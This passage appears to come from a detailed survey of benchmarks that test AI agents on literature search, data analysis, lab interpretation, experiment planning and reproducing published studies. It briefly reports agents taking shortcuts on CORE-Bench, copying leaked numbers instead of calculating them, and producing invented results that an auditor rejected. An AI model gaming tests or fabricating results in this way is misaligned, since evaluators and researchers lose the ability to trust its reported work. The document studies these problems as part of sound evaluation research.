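In April 2026, Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) added newer models. The best overall score, which also covers coding, data analysis and whole projects, rose from 53% to 58%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.7. Literature scores rose only moderately, and GPT-5.5 narrowly beat the best Claude model on them. Ai2 announced this ranking without the category scores. Even a category score would hide large differences between tests. Asta v0's 2025 literature score of 62.2% is an average of the results in the table, which range from 37.6% to 90.7%, with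 the two forms of LitQA2 given half weight each.

### AutoResearchBench

Several of the models in Ai2's April update scored below 10% on *AutoResearchBench* (2026), which appeared the same month. It has 1,000 computer science questions and a searchable collection of more than three million papers. In 600 of the questions, the agent has to identify a single paper or recognise that none fits, which is the correct answer for 60 of them. In the other 400, it has to find every paper that meets a list of conditions.

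The single-paper questions hide even the paper's topic. One gives three clues: an author had earlier written a preprint about predicting ordered sequences of points, one of the paper's algorithms compares items using a shape with sides one unit long, and three components account for about a third of the variance in some learned vectors. Annotators took such details from each paper's full text, avoided its main claims and reworded the clues so that keywords wouldn't match. They then discarded every question that a simple search, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, or a person given ten minutes could solve.

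Claude Opus 4.6 did best on these questions, with 9.39%. Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.96% and Gemini 3 Flash 2.75%, even though the annotators had removed every question those two models solved while the benchmark was being built. They presumably scored above zero because agents' results vary from run to run. According to the AutoResearchBench Team's project page, Kimi K2.5 found the right paper for 6.0% of the questions in a single run and for 24.2% in at least one of sixteen runs. A user who didn't know the answer would have to work out which run to trust.

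All of these models used the same scaffold and search tool. OpenAI's deep research product, which used its own search, found 11 of 50 randomly chosen papers (22%). This is well above the best model's score, though 50 questions is a small sample.

For the complete collections, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest IoU, 9.31%, with average recall of 17.8% and average precision of 16.9%. Since a question has about nine right answers on average, this is roughly equivalent to listing nine or ten papers, of which one or two are right. Sonnet 4.6 had nearly twice the recall, 34.1%, but only 5.9% precision, and its IoU was lower. The instructions may partly explain these results, because they told agents to include only papers that met every condition but also to prioritise recall, while IoU penalises every wrong paper.

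In September 2026, Li and Zhao ran a model listed as gpt-5.6-luna on the 540 single-paper questions that have an answer (*Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, 2026). The model found 17.8% of the papers when told to search with the full text of the question, and 24.6% when it wrote short keyword queries. These scores aren't comparable with the 9.39%, because about half of the roughly 7,700 papers with searchable full text were answers to the benchmark's questions.

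With keyword queries, the right paper appeared in the agent's search results for 476 of the 540 questions, but the agent answered only 133 correctly. In 277 of the failures, the paper was in the results but the agent never looked inside it. Even when the paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent didn't examine it in 47% of cases.

Li and Zhao then made the agent look inside a paper after each search before it could search again or answer. It made 27% more attempts to read papers, but most of the extra attempts were on the wrong papers, and the number of questions on which it examined the right paper rose only from 191 to 199. Accuracy stayed at 24.6%, because the agent answered 60 questions correctly that it had previously got wrong and got 60 wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Better search tools alone would therefore not be enough for this agent, which also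 has to recognise which search results to examine.

### Why the scores are so far apart

AstaBench had already shown much of the gap between nearly 90% for cited reports and 9% for finding papers. Asta v0 scored 87.7% on its reports and 37.6% on PaperFindingBench. An agent writing a report needs only enough good sources to cover the expected points. It can leave out papers it didn't find, and a reader may not notice, but an agent looking for one particular paper has to find that paper.

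The questions also differ in how much help they give. A LitQA2 question names its subject and allows the agent 30 papers, whereas AutoResearchBench disguises the subject and allows one. Its designers also removed the questions that models could already solve, which alone would have lowered the scores. The 9.39% figure therefore applies to searches that two agents and a person given ten minutes had failed to complete, and does not estimate how often an agent can find a paper that a scientist half remembers.

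The high scores for reports also depend on how the reports are measured. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* includes a test of how well AI-written surveys of a field support answers to questions about that field. On a scale where the human-written survey scores 10, four systems scored between 1.48 and 3.19 on topic-specific questions. A report can cover the points on a judge's list and cite them properly while containing much less than an expert's survey.

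### When the reference list is incomplete

Precision, recall and IoU are accurate only if the grader has the complete list of relevant papers. Otherwise, an agent can lose marks for finding a relevant paper that the list's author missed. In the example with ten relevant papers, suppose that one of the agent's two "wrong" papers was in fact relevant. The agent would then have found seven of eleven relevant papers, so its precision should be 88% instead of 75%, and its IoU 58% instead of 50%.

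Each metadata query in PaperFindingBench comes with code that retrieves the complete list of matching papers from the database. This works only for conditions the database records, such as dates and citations, so it doesn't cover most scientific questions, which are about what a paper did or found.

Benchmarks often give the agent a published paper or its topic and compare the agent's results with the paper's bibliography. One problem is that the cited works may not be in the collection the agent can search. In *RWGBench*, the collection contains on average only 58.2% of the works cited in a related-work section, so *RWGBench* scores citations on 100 test papers for which the average is 97.9%.

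Authors also cite papers for reasons other than relevance to the topic. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) used an LLM judge to rate the references of 250 computer science papers. The judge rated 51% at least moderately relevant, compared with 86 to 88% of the papers on equally long lists from the two best automated methods. Many of the low-rated references were to software or standard techniques, which authors have good reason to cite. The 250 papers' own reference lists were also about 2.5 times as likely as the automated lists to include work by a paper's authors or their direct collaborators.

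This result shows that a bibliography is a poor answer key. An agent can lose recall by leaving out the citation for a standard training method, and lose precision by including a relevant paper that the authors never cited. The result doesn't show that the automated lists were better, because the judge had only the title and abstract of each cited paper, the automated methods ranked papers using the same information, and Sahu and colleagues haven't checked the judge against human ratings.

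High recall against such a list can also have little practical value. Sahu and colleagues raised recall from below 20% to above 80% by following the references of the papers they found, but the higher figure counts the first 10,000 papers the agent returned. The first 20 papers from their best method included 9.6% of the references it was meant to find.

AutoResearchBench tried to build complete lists of relevant papers from scratch. Three models wrote about ten search queries per question, which produced 31,734 candidate papers. After a quick check of the abstracts, the models read 20,251 full texts and accepted 4,887. Human experts then checked samples. The acceptance rule isn't entirely clear, since the main text requires all three models to agree and the appendix requires only a majority. The stricter rule would leave more relevant papers off the lists.

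To find out whether the answer lists had gaps, experts examined a random sample of papers that three leading models had submitted but that weren't on the lists, without knowing where the papers came from. They found that 96% of the sampled papers broke at least one of the stated conditions, so missing answers can't explain most of the low precision. The remaining 4% matters more for agents that submit many papers. At that rate, an agent that submitted 50 papers not on the list would have about two valid ones counted as errors.

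Some disagreements are about what the conditions mean. On a question about papers proving that certain market and game equilibria are hard to compute, the models accepted a paper on a related class of games, but a human expert rejected it because it mainly dealt with refinements of equilibria. Near misses of this sort made up 68% of a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on the collection questions. The designers attribute them partly to ambiguity in the questions.

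Another approach is to judge papers as agents submit them. For the queries in PaperFindingBench that describe a paper's content, Bragg and colleagues combine a small set of annotated papers with an LLM's judgments, so an agent can get credit for a relevant paper that nobody had listed. Recall remains an estimate, because the total number of relevant papers is unknown. An audit like AutoResearchBench's has the same limit, since it covers only papers that some agent submitted. A relevant paper that neither the designers nor the agents found doesn't count against any agent, so an agent's true recall is probably lower than its score.

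## Testing data analysis and interpretation

In most projects, after an agent finds the papers it needs, it works with data. This takes three abilities: running a prescribed analysis, choosing which analysis to run, and interpreting the result. A single "data analysis" score can hide how well an agent does each.

The mouse task tests whether an agent can run a prescribed analysis when its instructions mention the correction for processing day, and whether it can choose an analysis when they don't. Neither version tests whether the agent can interpret the results.

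Suppose the agent has found its 409 genes and the laboratory then asks what the drug does to the liver. Many of the genes control fat burning, so the agent reports that the drug acts on liver cells and makes them burn more fat. But the file of sample details also shows that the treated mice lost a tenth of their body weight. The drug may have reduced their appetite, and fasting switches on many of the same genes. To separate the two explanations, the laboratory would need another group of mice that get no drug and eat as little as the treated ones. A script that reads only answer.txt would still give this agent full marks.

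### ScienceAgentBench and DiscoveryBench

ScienceAgentBench, from 2024, mainly tests whether an agent can turn instructions into a working analysis. Its 102 tasks come from published papers in four disciplines, including computational biology and psychology. The agent receives a dataset and a task description and writes a Python program. According to Tu and colleagues, a script then compares the program's output with that of a reference program, using a measure suited to the field. Nine specialists helped review the tasks, but Tu and colleagues later found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. The best result in the original tests was 42.2%, from OpenAI's o1-preview, which is now two years old.

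DiscoveryBench (Majumder et al., 2024) gives the agent one or more datasets, a description of the columns and a question. The agent has to choose its own method and return a hypothesis that the data support. The benchmark has 264 tasks based on published papers in six fields, including sociology and engineering, and another 903 with synthetic data.

Two people can word the same hypothesis differently, so a script can't directly compare an agent's hypothesis with the reference. The benchmark instead splits each hypothesis into its context (where or for whom it holds), its variables and the relationship between them, and a language model compares each part with the reference. If the reference is "in male mice, a higher dose goes with higher activity of this gene", an agent that leaves out "male" gets the variables and the relationship right but the context wrong. The best system in 2024 scored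 25%.

DiscoveryBench therefore tests whether an agent can choose an analysis as well as run it. It only partly tests interpretation, because the agent has to find the pattern the paper reported but doesn't have to consider what else could have caused it. In the mouse example, the answer "treated mice have more active fat-burning genes" would match a reference answer with the same claim, even if the agent had not looked at the body weights.

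### From LAB-Bench to LABBench2

Researchers at FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, and Edison Scientific, a company that develops AI agents for science, have rebuilt their biology benchmarks several times as models improved. Their first benchmark, LAB-Bench (2024), covered everyday tasks such as finding a fact in a paper, reading a figure, looking up a database entry, spotting an error in a laboratory protocol and working with DNA sequences. All the questions were multiple choice to make grading easy. They also supplied most of the material, so an agent asked to read a figure didn't have to find it first.

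Models quickly caught up with experts. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, a preprint, compared 27 models on eight benchmarks, including parts of LAB-Bench, and found that the models beat the expert baselines on several of the hardest. By the time Laurent, Bou and colleagues introduced *LABBench2* (2026), some parts of LAB-Bench could no longer separate the best models.

The new version has 1,912 tasks, most of which require a written answer. Questions about figures and tables come in three forms: the agent is given only the image, is given the whole paper as a PDF, or has to find the paper first. Scores fell from each form to the next, so the agents' main difficulty was locating the figure or table, which most could read well once they had it.

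Some of the molecular biology tasks, such as designing primers, have many right answers. Primers are short pieces of DNA that mark the two ends of a stretch to copy. The grader simulates the copying reaction with the agent's primers and checks the product, rather than comparing the primers with a reference pair. The 14 cloning tasks ask for a complete plan for assembling a piece of DNA, and a program then simulates the plan.

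A new set of 150 questions comes closer to testing interpretation. Each asks why a panel of medical experts excluded a particular study from a systematic review. The agent gets no checklist of possible faults, so it has to work out whether, for example, the study had the wrong comparison group for the review's question.

Compared with LAB-Bench, accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model and the type of task. Some of this drop comes from removing the answer options, since a guess at a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. Access to web search and code helped greatly on some tasks, and with these tools the models scored about equally well on DNA sequences. Even with the tools, retrieving an entry from a specialised database remained among the hardest tasks. The tests used models from around the start of 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro.

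### BixBench and BixBench3

The questions in LAB-Bench and LABBench2 are mostly short and separate. BixBench, which FutureHouse and its partners released in 2025, tests longer data analyses. Its basic unit is a capsule, which the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes as containing a biological hypothesis or finding, the data behind it, the analysis code, the conclusions and a set of questions that a grader can mark. Some capsules repeat an analysis from a published study, while others require the agent to construct its own.

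Each of the 205 tasks is graded by an LLM judge, an exact text match or a check that a number falls within a range. In the first tests, in early 2025, the best model answered about 17% of the open questions correctly. Later scores need to be compared with care because testers don't all grade the same way. For example, *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) gave the agent's written answer to a second model, which picked the closest multiple-choice option. A vague answer can get credit under that rule just by ruling out the other options.

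*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), which Edison published in August, has far longer tasks. Each of its 20 tasks is based on a whole computational study and starts from the raw data, 67 gigabytes on average. The agent has up to 24 hours to produce 4 to 14 output files, such as a table of gene activity or a list of genes that differ between groups. In one task, about a gene in roundworms, the agent analyses two kinds of RNA separately, then combines the results to find changes that occur in both.

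The instructions state the research question and name the tools, settings and comparisons to use, without giving the paper's results. The agent can download software, but a language model reviews its other web requests and blocks access to the source paper.

A script scores each output file against the published one. It uses up to four measures, depending on what is in the file:

- For row and column names, such as the genes in a table, it uses the F1 score.
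- For numbers, it uses Lin's concordance correlation coefficient.
- For labels, such as cell types, it averages the F1 scores for the different labels.
- For regions of the genome, it checks how far the agent's regions overlap the published ones.

Lin's coefficient is stricter than ordinary correlation because it also penalises differences in scale. For published values $x$ and the agent's values $y$, it is

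$$\rho_c = \frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $s_{xy}$ is the covariance, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the means. If the published values are 1, 2 and 3 and the agent's are 2, 4 and 6, the ordinary correlation is a perfect 1, but Lin's coefficient is only 0.36.

The script multiplies a file's measures together, and the file passes if the product is at least 0.80. Small errors therefore compound. A table with 0.95 for its genes, 1 for its samples and 0.84 for its values gets 0.798 and fails. A task's score is the share of its files that pass.

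Koch and colleagues chose the 0.80 threshold after experts judged whether 25 of the agents' files kept the main biological meaning of the original. The files they accepted scored 0.80 on average. Because this was an average, some acceptable files must have scored lower, and the threshold would fail them. Some rejected files may also have scored higher. A pass is therefore a rough sign that the biology is right, and a fail is weaker evidence that it is wrong.

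GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 0.48, followed by Kimi K3 at 0.47 and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.46 each. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41, partly because it put some files in the wrong format on three tasks. The tests predate GPT-6 Astra. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

Pass rates on BixBench3 rose and then fell as the analysis progressed. Across the models, 30% of the files that come directly from the raw data passed, 44% of those one step later, and 24% of those after three or more steps. Koch's summary for Edison's website, *BixBench3* (2026), describes performance as generally declining along the analysis. One possible reason for the initial rise is that a table of raw counts has to match thousands of numbers, while a list of the genes that differ may still be correct despite small errors in those counts. Data size had a clearer effect, with models averaging 0.37 on tasks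 with less than 50 gigabytes of data and 0.10 on tasks with more than 100.

An LLM judge also labelled what had gone wrong in each run. The worst quarter of runs were about twice as likely as the average run to stop too early or repeat the same failing step. Of the best 65 runs, one stopped too early and none got stuck repeating a step. Many of the low scores therefore reflect trouble managing a long job on a computer, and are weak evidence of how well the agent understands biology.

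BixBench3 is much longer than BixBench but narrower in one way, because the agent no longer chooses the method. Koch and colleagues prescribe the method because an agent that used a different, equally valid one could get different numbers and fail.

### When two defensible analyses disagree

Human researchers can reach different conclusions from the same data. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

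Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran a similar experiment with AI agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They used the football data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. All agents given the same dataset tested the same hypothesis and estimated the same quantity, but each chose how to do the analysis. Another model then read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and rejected those with invented results or clear errors of method, leaving 3,303.

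Even the runs that passed the audit reached different results. Those using the survey data tested whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Some valid runs found a positive effect and others a negative one, depending on choices such as which other variables to control for and how to combine survey years. The auditor was also a language model, so some of the 3,303 analyses may contain errors it missed. But human teams disagree in much the same way, so errors probably don't explain all of the variation.

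The agents' conclusions also depended on the wording of their instructions. Some instructions called the hypothesis implausible, while others openly encouraged the agent to look for a supporting result. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed between these two extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Changing only whether the instructions called the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference.

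Sometimes a single choice accounts for nearly all of the disagreement between agents. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the American stock market. One question was how fast trading volume had grown. Volume can be measured in shares or dollars, and dollar volume grows faster when the price rises. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variance in the agents' answers. The middle half of all the answers spanned 10.7 percentage points of growth per year, but among agents that used the same measure, it spanned no more than 0.25.

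Another question was whether the market had become more efficient, and the sign of the result depended on the measure agents chose. Many used autocorrelation, which is how well one price movement predicts the next. Those that took its absolute value found a typical change of +1.6% a year, while those that kept its sign found −0.6%.

Gao and Xiao let AI agents correct each other's work. Written reviews from other AI agents left the spread of the agents' answers almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced the spread a lot, but largely because they copied the reports' choices, so a benchmark author can't treat the resulting agreement as evidence that the answer is right.

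Published papers can also be unreliable sources of reference answers. Gao and Xiao built a system of agents that lists the analysis choices behind a published result, screens out the invalid ones before seeing any estimates, and runs the remaining analyses. They applied it to ten studies from a management journal. The system reproduced every original estimate, but for two studies, none of the analyses that passed the screening gave a statistically significant result in the published direction. An agent that analysed the data from either of those studies well could fail a test based on the paper's conclusion.

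Accepting a wider range of answers can let crude analyses pass along with reasonable ones, as the mouse task shows. Suppose one tissue sample looks slightly degraded, and it would be reasonable either to keep it or to leave it out. An agent that leaves it out finds 380 genes and scores 0, because the grader accepts only answers within 2% of 412. Widening the range to 10% would let 380 pass, but it would also let 371 pass, which is the result of the cruder test that an agent wrote when it had no statistics package.

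OpenAI dealt with this in GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 problems in genetics and related fields, by simulating the data so that each problem has a known answer. The designers adjust each problem until all reasonable choices lead to an accepted answer, then check that plausible but wrong analyses don't. In the mouse task, they might make the drug's effects large enough that one degraded sample hardly matters, and the effect of processing day large enough that an agent can't pass without correcting for it.

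GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of GeneBench-Pro problems in June 2026, or 31.5% in a mode that uses more computation. GPT-5 had scored below 5% on the original GeneBench, which was easier. Reviewers estimated that a typical GeneBench-Pro problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours. One reviewer, a data scientist, thought most agents failed because they weren't cautious enough about problems in the data, such as samples with the wrong ancestry label.

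This design still depends on someone deciding which choices are reasonable. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems, which helps. Simulation also can't resolve a case like the trading volumes, where the data are fine but the question has two meanings. The question writer has to specify which meaning is intended, or accept either answer if the agent states which meaning it used. Questions on which even careful experts disagree need grading without a single reference number, as the Center for Open Science is planning.

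### Reading raw results

BixBench3 and GeneBench-Pro start from files of numbers, but a biologist at the bench more often has to interpret a picture, such as a photograph of bacteria growing on a plate. OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench for this kind of work in November 2026. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes its 100 routine tasks, which use raw experimental data. Benchmarks that use figures from scientific papers can miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday lab work, because researchers tend to publish their clearest figures.

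According to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, the tasks come from real experiments at Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, and include gels, plates, microscope images and instrument readings. It reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%. These are averages of partial credit, so Astra may have completely solved far fewer than two thirds of the tasks.

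Astra misread images in two different ways. In one task, it had to count the bacterial colonies on a plate. It missed some colonies and marked others where there were none, and its total was about 12% too high. In another task, it had to pick a colony using a gel, on which pieces of DNA appear as bands. Astra correctly saw two patterns of bands, but it mixed up what each pattern stood for and chose the wrong colony. A grader who checked only its description of the gel would have missed this mistake.

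### Choosing the next experiment

A result is mostly useful for deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests how well agents make that decision. The benchmark, which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, comes from Gamow Labs, a company that produces biological data for AI developers. It uses 20 decisions from the private records of laboratories working on drugs and genomics. The agent sees the records that existed just before each decision and has to commit to a next step. The grader checks its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory concluded and did.

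GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Grok 4.7 followed with 29.6%, Muse Spark 1.3 with 28.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 18.4%. The agents did better at describing earlier experiments than at choosing between options:

| What the criterion asks for | Average pass rate | Criteria that no agent passed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what something is | 47% | 32% |
| Reconstruct or explain | 38% | 37% |
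| Qualify a claim | 33% | 39% |
| Combine evidence | 31% | 38% |
| Work out or read off a quantity | 30% | 46% |
| Choose, commit or rank | 21% | 64% |

Reilly and colleagues write that agents "excel" at interpreting previous experiments, which overstates a pass rate of 47%. That rate is still much higher than the comparison figure of 21%, and none of the five agents met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

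In one task, a compound that kills cells also triggers a strong early response in a set of inflammation genes. The response might kill the cells or just happen at the same time. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out which, but ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues added a sentence telling Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish causation from correlation, it met 15 of the 20 criteria instead of 4.

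They added a sentence like this to five tasks on which every agent had got the main decision wrong, and Astra then got all five right. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. The results fit that conclusion, since the hints contained no new biology. But the people who wrote the hints knew the answers, and knowing which consideration matters is a large part of choosing an experiment. Each hint was also tested only once, so some of the improvement could be luck.

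LabBench is small, and each agent attempted each task only once. The company behind it has an interest in the result, since it offers to produce more tasks of this kind for customers. It also reworked tasks that an agent solved too easily, which lowered the scores. More fundamentally, the reference answer is a laboratory's own decision, and a different experiment that nobody ran might have worked as well or better.

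A simulation avoids this last problem, because the designer can measure how well any choice turns out. In Feng's *SlowLab* (2026), an agent has a simulated year to find the best way to run a greenhouse. It decides what to try in four compartments, which measurements to read and whether to stop a crop early, and it can't undo anything. *SlowLab* tests its final recommendation on weather the agent hasn't seen. Feng tested three low-cost models on 48 simulated sites. They ended up near a standard grower's setting and clearly behind Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses the results so far to pick the next trial.

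The agents planted all the compartments at the same time, in two batches, so nothing they measured during a season could change what they planted in it. Feng also gave the agents' evidence to other methods, but their recommendations weren't significantly better. This suggests that the models' starting points and choice of experiments limited them more than their interpretation of the results did. Stronger models might do better, but the finding agrees with LabBench, though the two benchmarks have little else in common.

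Reading results and choosing what to do next are harder to separate when something goes wrong during an experiment. AI Scientists' Last Exam, another benchmark from November 2026, lets models run experiments in real automated laboratories. In some runs, the equipment began dispensing the wrong amounts of liquid partway through, without warning to the model. DeepTech深科技 reports that the models got back to their target in 12 of 20 such runs. In one, Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that the system had changed, but it kept mixing measurements from before and after the change and recovered only in the last round. Kimi noticed the same kind of inconsistency, attributed it to noise and never recovered.

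## Testing the reproduction of published studies

In a reproduction task, the original researchers have already chosen the experiment and published its result, and the agent has to obtain that result again. This can mean different things. Suppose a laboratory publishes a study of a drug in mice, and its analysis identifies 412 genes. An agent could run the laboratory's script on the laboratory's data and check that it gives 412 genes. It could write a new script from the description in the paper and run it on the same data. Or it could test whether the drug has the same effect in mice that the laboratory never studied.

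Only the last of these is replication, which tests a claim on new data. The others are reproduction, with or without the authors' code. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between old and new data, but benchmark names don't always follow it. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) and *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) call their tasks replication, although both have agents rebuild the original study.

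Running existing code is mainly a software task. The code may need packages that no longer install or refer to files on the author's computer, and the agent must also find the right number in the output. An agent that works from the paper alone must also fill in whatever the paper left out, and it has no working program to compare with its own. For a replication, the agent must find or collect new data and decide whether they are similar enough for a fair test. It should also decide what result would confirm the claim before seeing the data, so that it can't pick a criterion they happen to meet.

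All three kinds of task give the designer a known result to grade against, but they carry a high risk of leakage, as do other tasks based on published papers. To reduce this risk, Ye and colleagues removed the key numbers from the papers they used. When they put the numbers back, some agents' scores rose by 15 to 20% or more because the agents copied values instead of calculating them.

### Running the authors' code

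The best-known test of this kind is CORE-Bench, which a team at Princeton University released in 2024. Its hardest level has 45 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. The agent gets a paper's code, data and README file, but no instructions for setting up the software. It has to get the code running and answer questions about the output, such as which group of patients has the highest median for a measure of heart shape. The team ran each paper's code three times, and a numerical answer is correct if it falls within a range calculated from those runs. SUPER, another benchmark from 2024, also tests whether agents can set up and run code from research repositories.

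The best agent in 2024 scored 21% on CORE-Bench's hardest level, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). A year later, the Princeton team declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, after Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% within about a week. The announcement makes it possible to break the rise into parts.

Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, so the first 21 points presumably came mostly from better models. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Anthropic's Claude Code and got 78%, a gain of 36 points from the scaffold. The last 17 points came from corrected grading. The team found that its script had rejected valid answers on eight tasks, for example over tiny rounding differences, and dropped a ninth task because its data were no longer online.

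The 36 points aren't a general measure of how much better Claude Code is, because the effect of the change depended on the model. These are the scores before the grading corrections:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The team didn't know why Opus 4.5 gained so much, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weak models and hindered strong ones. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the higher-scoring Claude Code run also cost less, at $87 for the whole set compared with $153 and $169 for the two 42% runs.

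The 95% may also include answers that the agent got without reproducing anything. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, read the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, with some overlap. In one task, an agent could guess the label of a blue line from the plotting software's default order of colours. The researchers repaired or removed the affected tasks and added new ones, bringing the set to 39 tasks.

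The scores stayed high. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks with CORE-Agent, the scaffold that had seemed to lower Opus 4.5's score. Opus 4.5 now scored 82% with CORE-Agent and 90% with Claude Code, a difference of only three tasks. GPT-5.4's score still depended heavily on the scaffold, rising from 51% with CORE-Agent to 95% with OpenAI's Codex. Two agents also solved every task in a separate set of 19, mostly from engineering and physics, so the high scores weren't limited to the original fields.

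In the logs, agents reached the right answer 95% of the time when they found and fixed the cause of a crash, and 68% of the time when they gave up on the original code and wrote their own.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether an agent helps people do this work. Five of them made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers, half with GPT-5.4 in Codex and half without AI. The attempts without AI took about 2.1 times as long, and in 19 of the 25 assisted attempts the agent did everything itself. They measured speed and had no verified answers to check the results against.

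Solving CORE-Bench doesn't show that an agent can rerun any paper, because the Princeton team included only code that it had already run successfully and that finished within 45 minutes. For *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and set a target number and a tolerance for each. They checked that the papers' files were available but didn't run the experiments first. On the 34 papers with code, data and a trained model all available, the best of four agents reproduced 41% of the targets. That agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Stronger agents would probably do better, but the study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost.

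### Rebuilding a study from the paper

In the same study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27% of the targets when the authors had released code and data but no trained model, and 12% when they had released no code. The best agent on the papers without code, Muse Spark 1.2, reproduced 15%. This comparison is rough because the papers are different, and those without code may also be harder in other ways. But 58 of the 73 successful runs across all the agents used the authors' own main program, which suggests that having that program matters a great deal.

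The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Lack of computing time wasn't the main obstacle, since failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average.

In OpenAI's PaperBench, the agent receives one of 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference, along with clarifications from the paper's authors, and has to write all the code for the experiments without the original code. The rules forbid it to use websites that host that code. The agent submits a folder with a script that runs everything, and the testers run the script on a fresh computer to separate results that the code produces from numbers that the agent typed in.

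An LLM judge then grades the work against 8,316 small criteria, which OpenAI wrote with the papers' authors. The judge had an F1 score of 0.83 when tested against human graders. In the first results, which date from April 2025 and are now out of date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a machine-learning PhD scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. Testers don't often repeat the full benchmark because it is expensive. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) puts the cost of one evaluation of all 20 papers at about $832.

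### How a weighted tree turns criteria into a score

A PaperBench score of 21% doesn't mean that an agent reproduced 21% of the papers. Each rubric is a tree. The trunk is the whole reproduction, the branches are its main parts, and the leaves are criteria that the judge passes (1) or fails (0). Some leaves are about whether the code looks right, some about whether it ran, and some about whether the results match the paper. The score of any branch is the weighted average of the scores below it,

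$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $S_i$ is the score of part $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The same calculation, repeated up to the trunk, gives the final score.

A hypothetical paper's main finding is that a new way of training an image classifier raises its accuracy from 80% to 85%. An agent writes and runs code for both the original and new training methods, and the classifier reaches 80% accuracy with each.

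| Branch (weight) | Leaf (weight) | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| New method (2) | The code implements the method (2) | 1 |
| | The training run finishes (1) | 1 |
| | Accuracy is about 85% (1) | 0 |
| Standard method (1) | The code implements the method (1) | 1 |
| | The training run finishes (1) | 1 |
| | Accuracy is about 80% (1) | 1 |
| Main finding (1) | The new method is about five points better (1) | 0 |

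The first branch scores $(2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75$, the second scores 1 and the third scores 0. The total is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.75 + 1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0}{4} = 0.625.$$

The agent scores 62.5% even though the paper's main claim is that the new method has an advantage, and the agent's experiment found none. It would still have scored 33% if it had written the same code and never run it.

Starace and colleagues give credit for code and completed runs so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. If only the result leaves counted, an agent that made one small error at the end could score the same as one that did nothing. They also offer a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code leaves. o1 scored 43.4% on this version, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same scaffold. The agent in the example would score 100% on the code-only version.

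### PaperBenchX

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) extends the design of PaperBench beyond machine learning, to 93 papers on subjects such as antennas, optical devices, chemistry, materials, biology and robotics. It reports partial credit and complete success separately. In each task, the agent has to carry out one important experiment from a paper in specialised software, such as an electromagnetic field simulator, within a time limit of 4 to 72 hours. A simulation can run without errors and still represent the wrong antenna, so a working program is weaker evidence of success here than in many other coding tasks.

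After the agent finishes, the testers delete all its results, rerun its program from scratch and grade only the new output. Automatic checks cover units and tolerances, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges whatever needs scientific interpretation. The 3,168 criteria are weighted as in PaperBench. A paper counts as fully reproduced if its weighted score is above 90%.

| Agent's model | Average score | Fully reproduced |
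|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 14.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12.9% |
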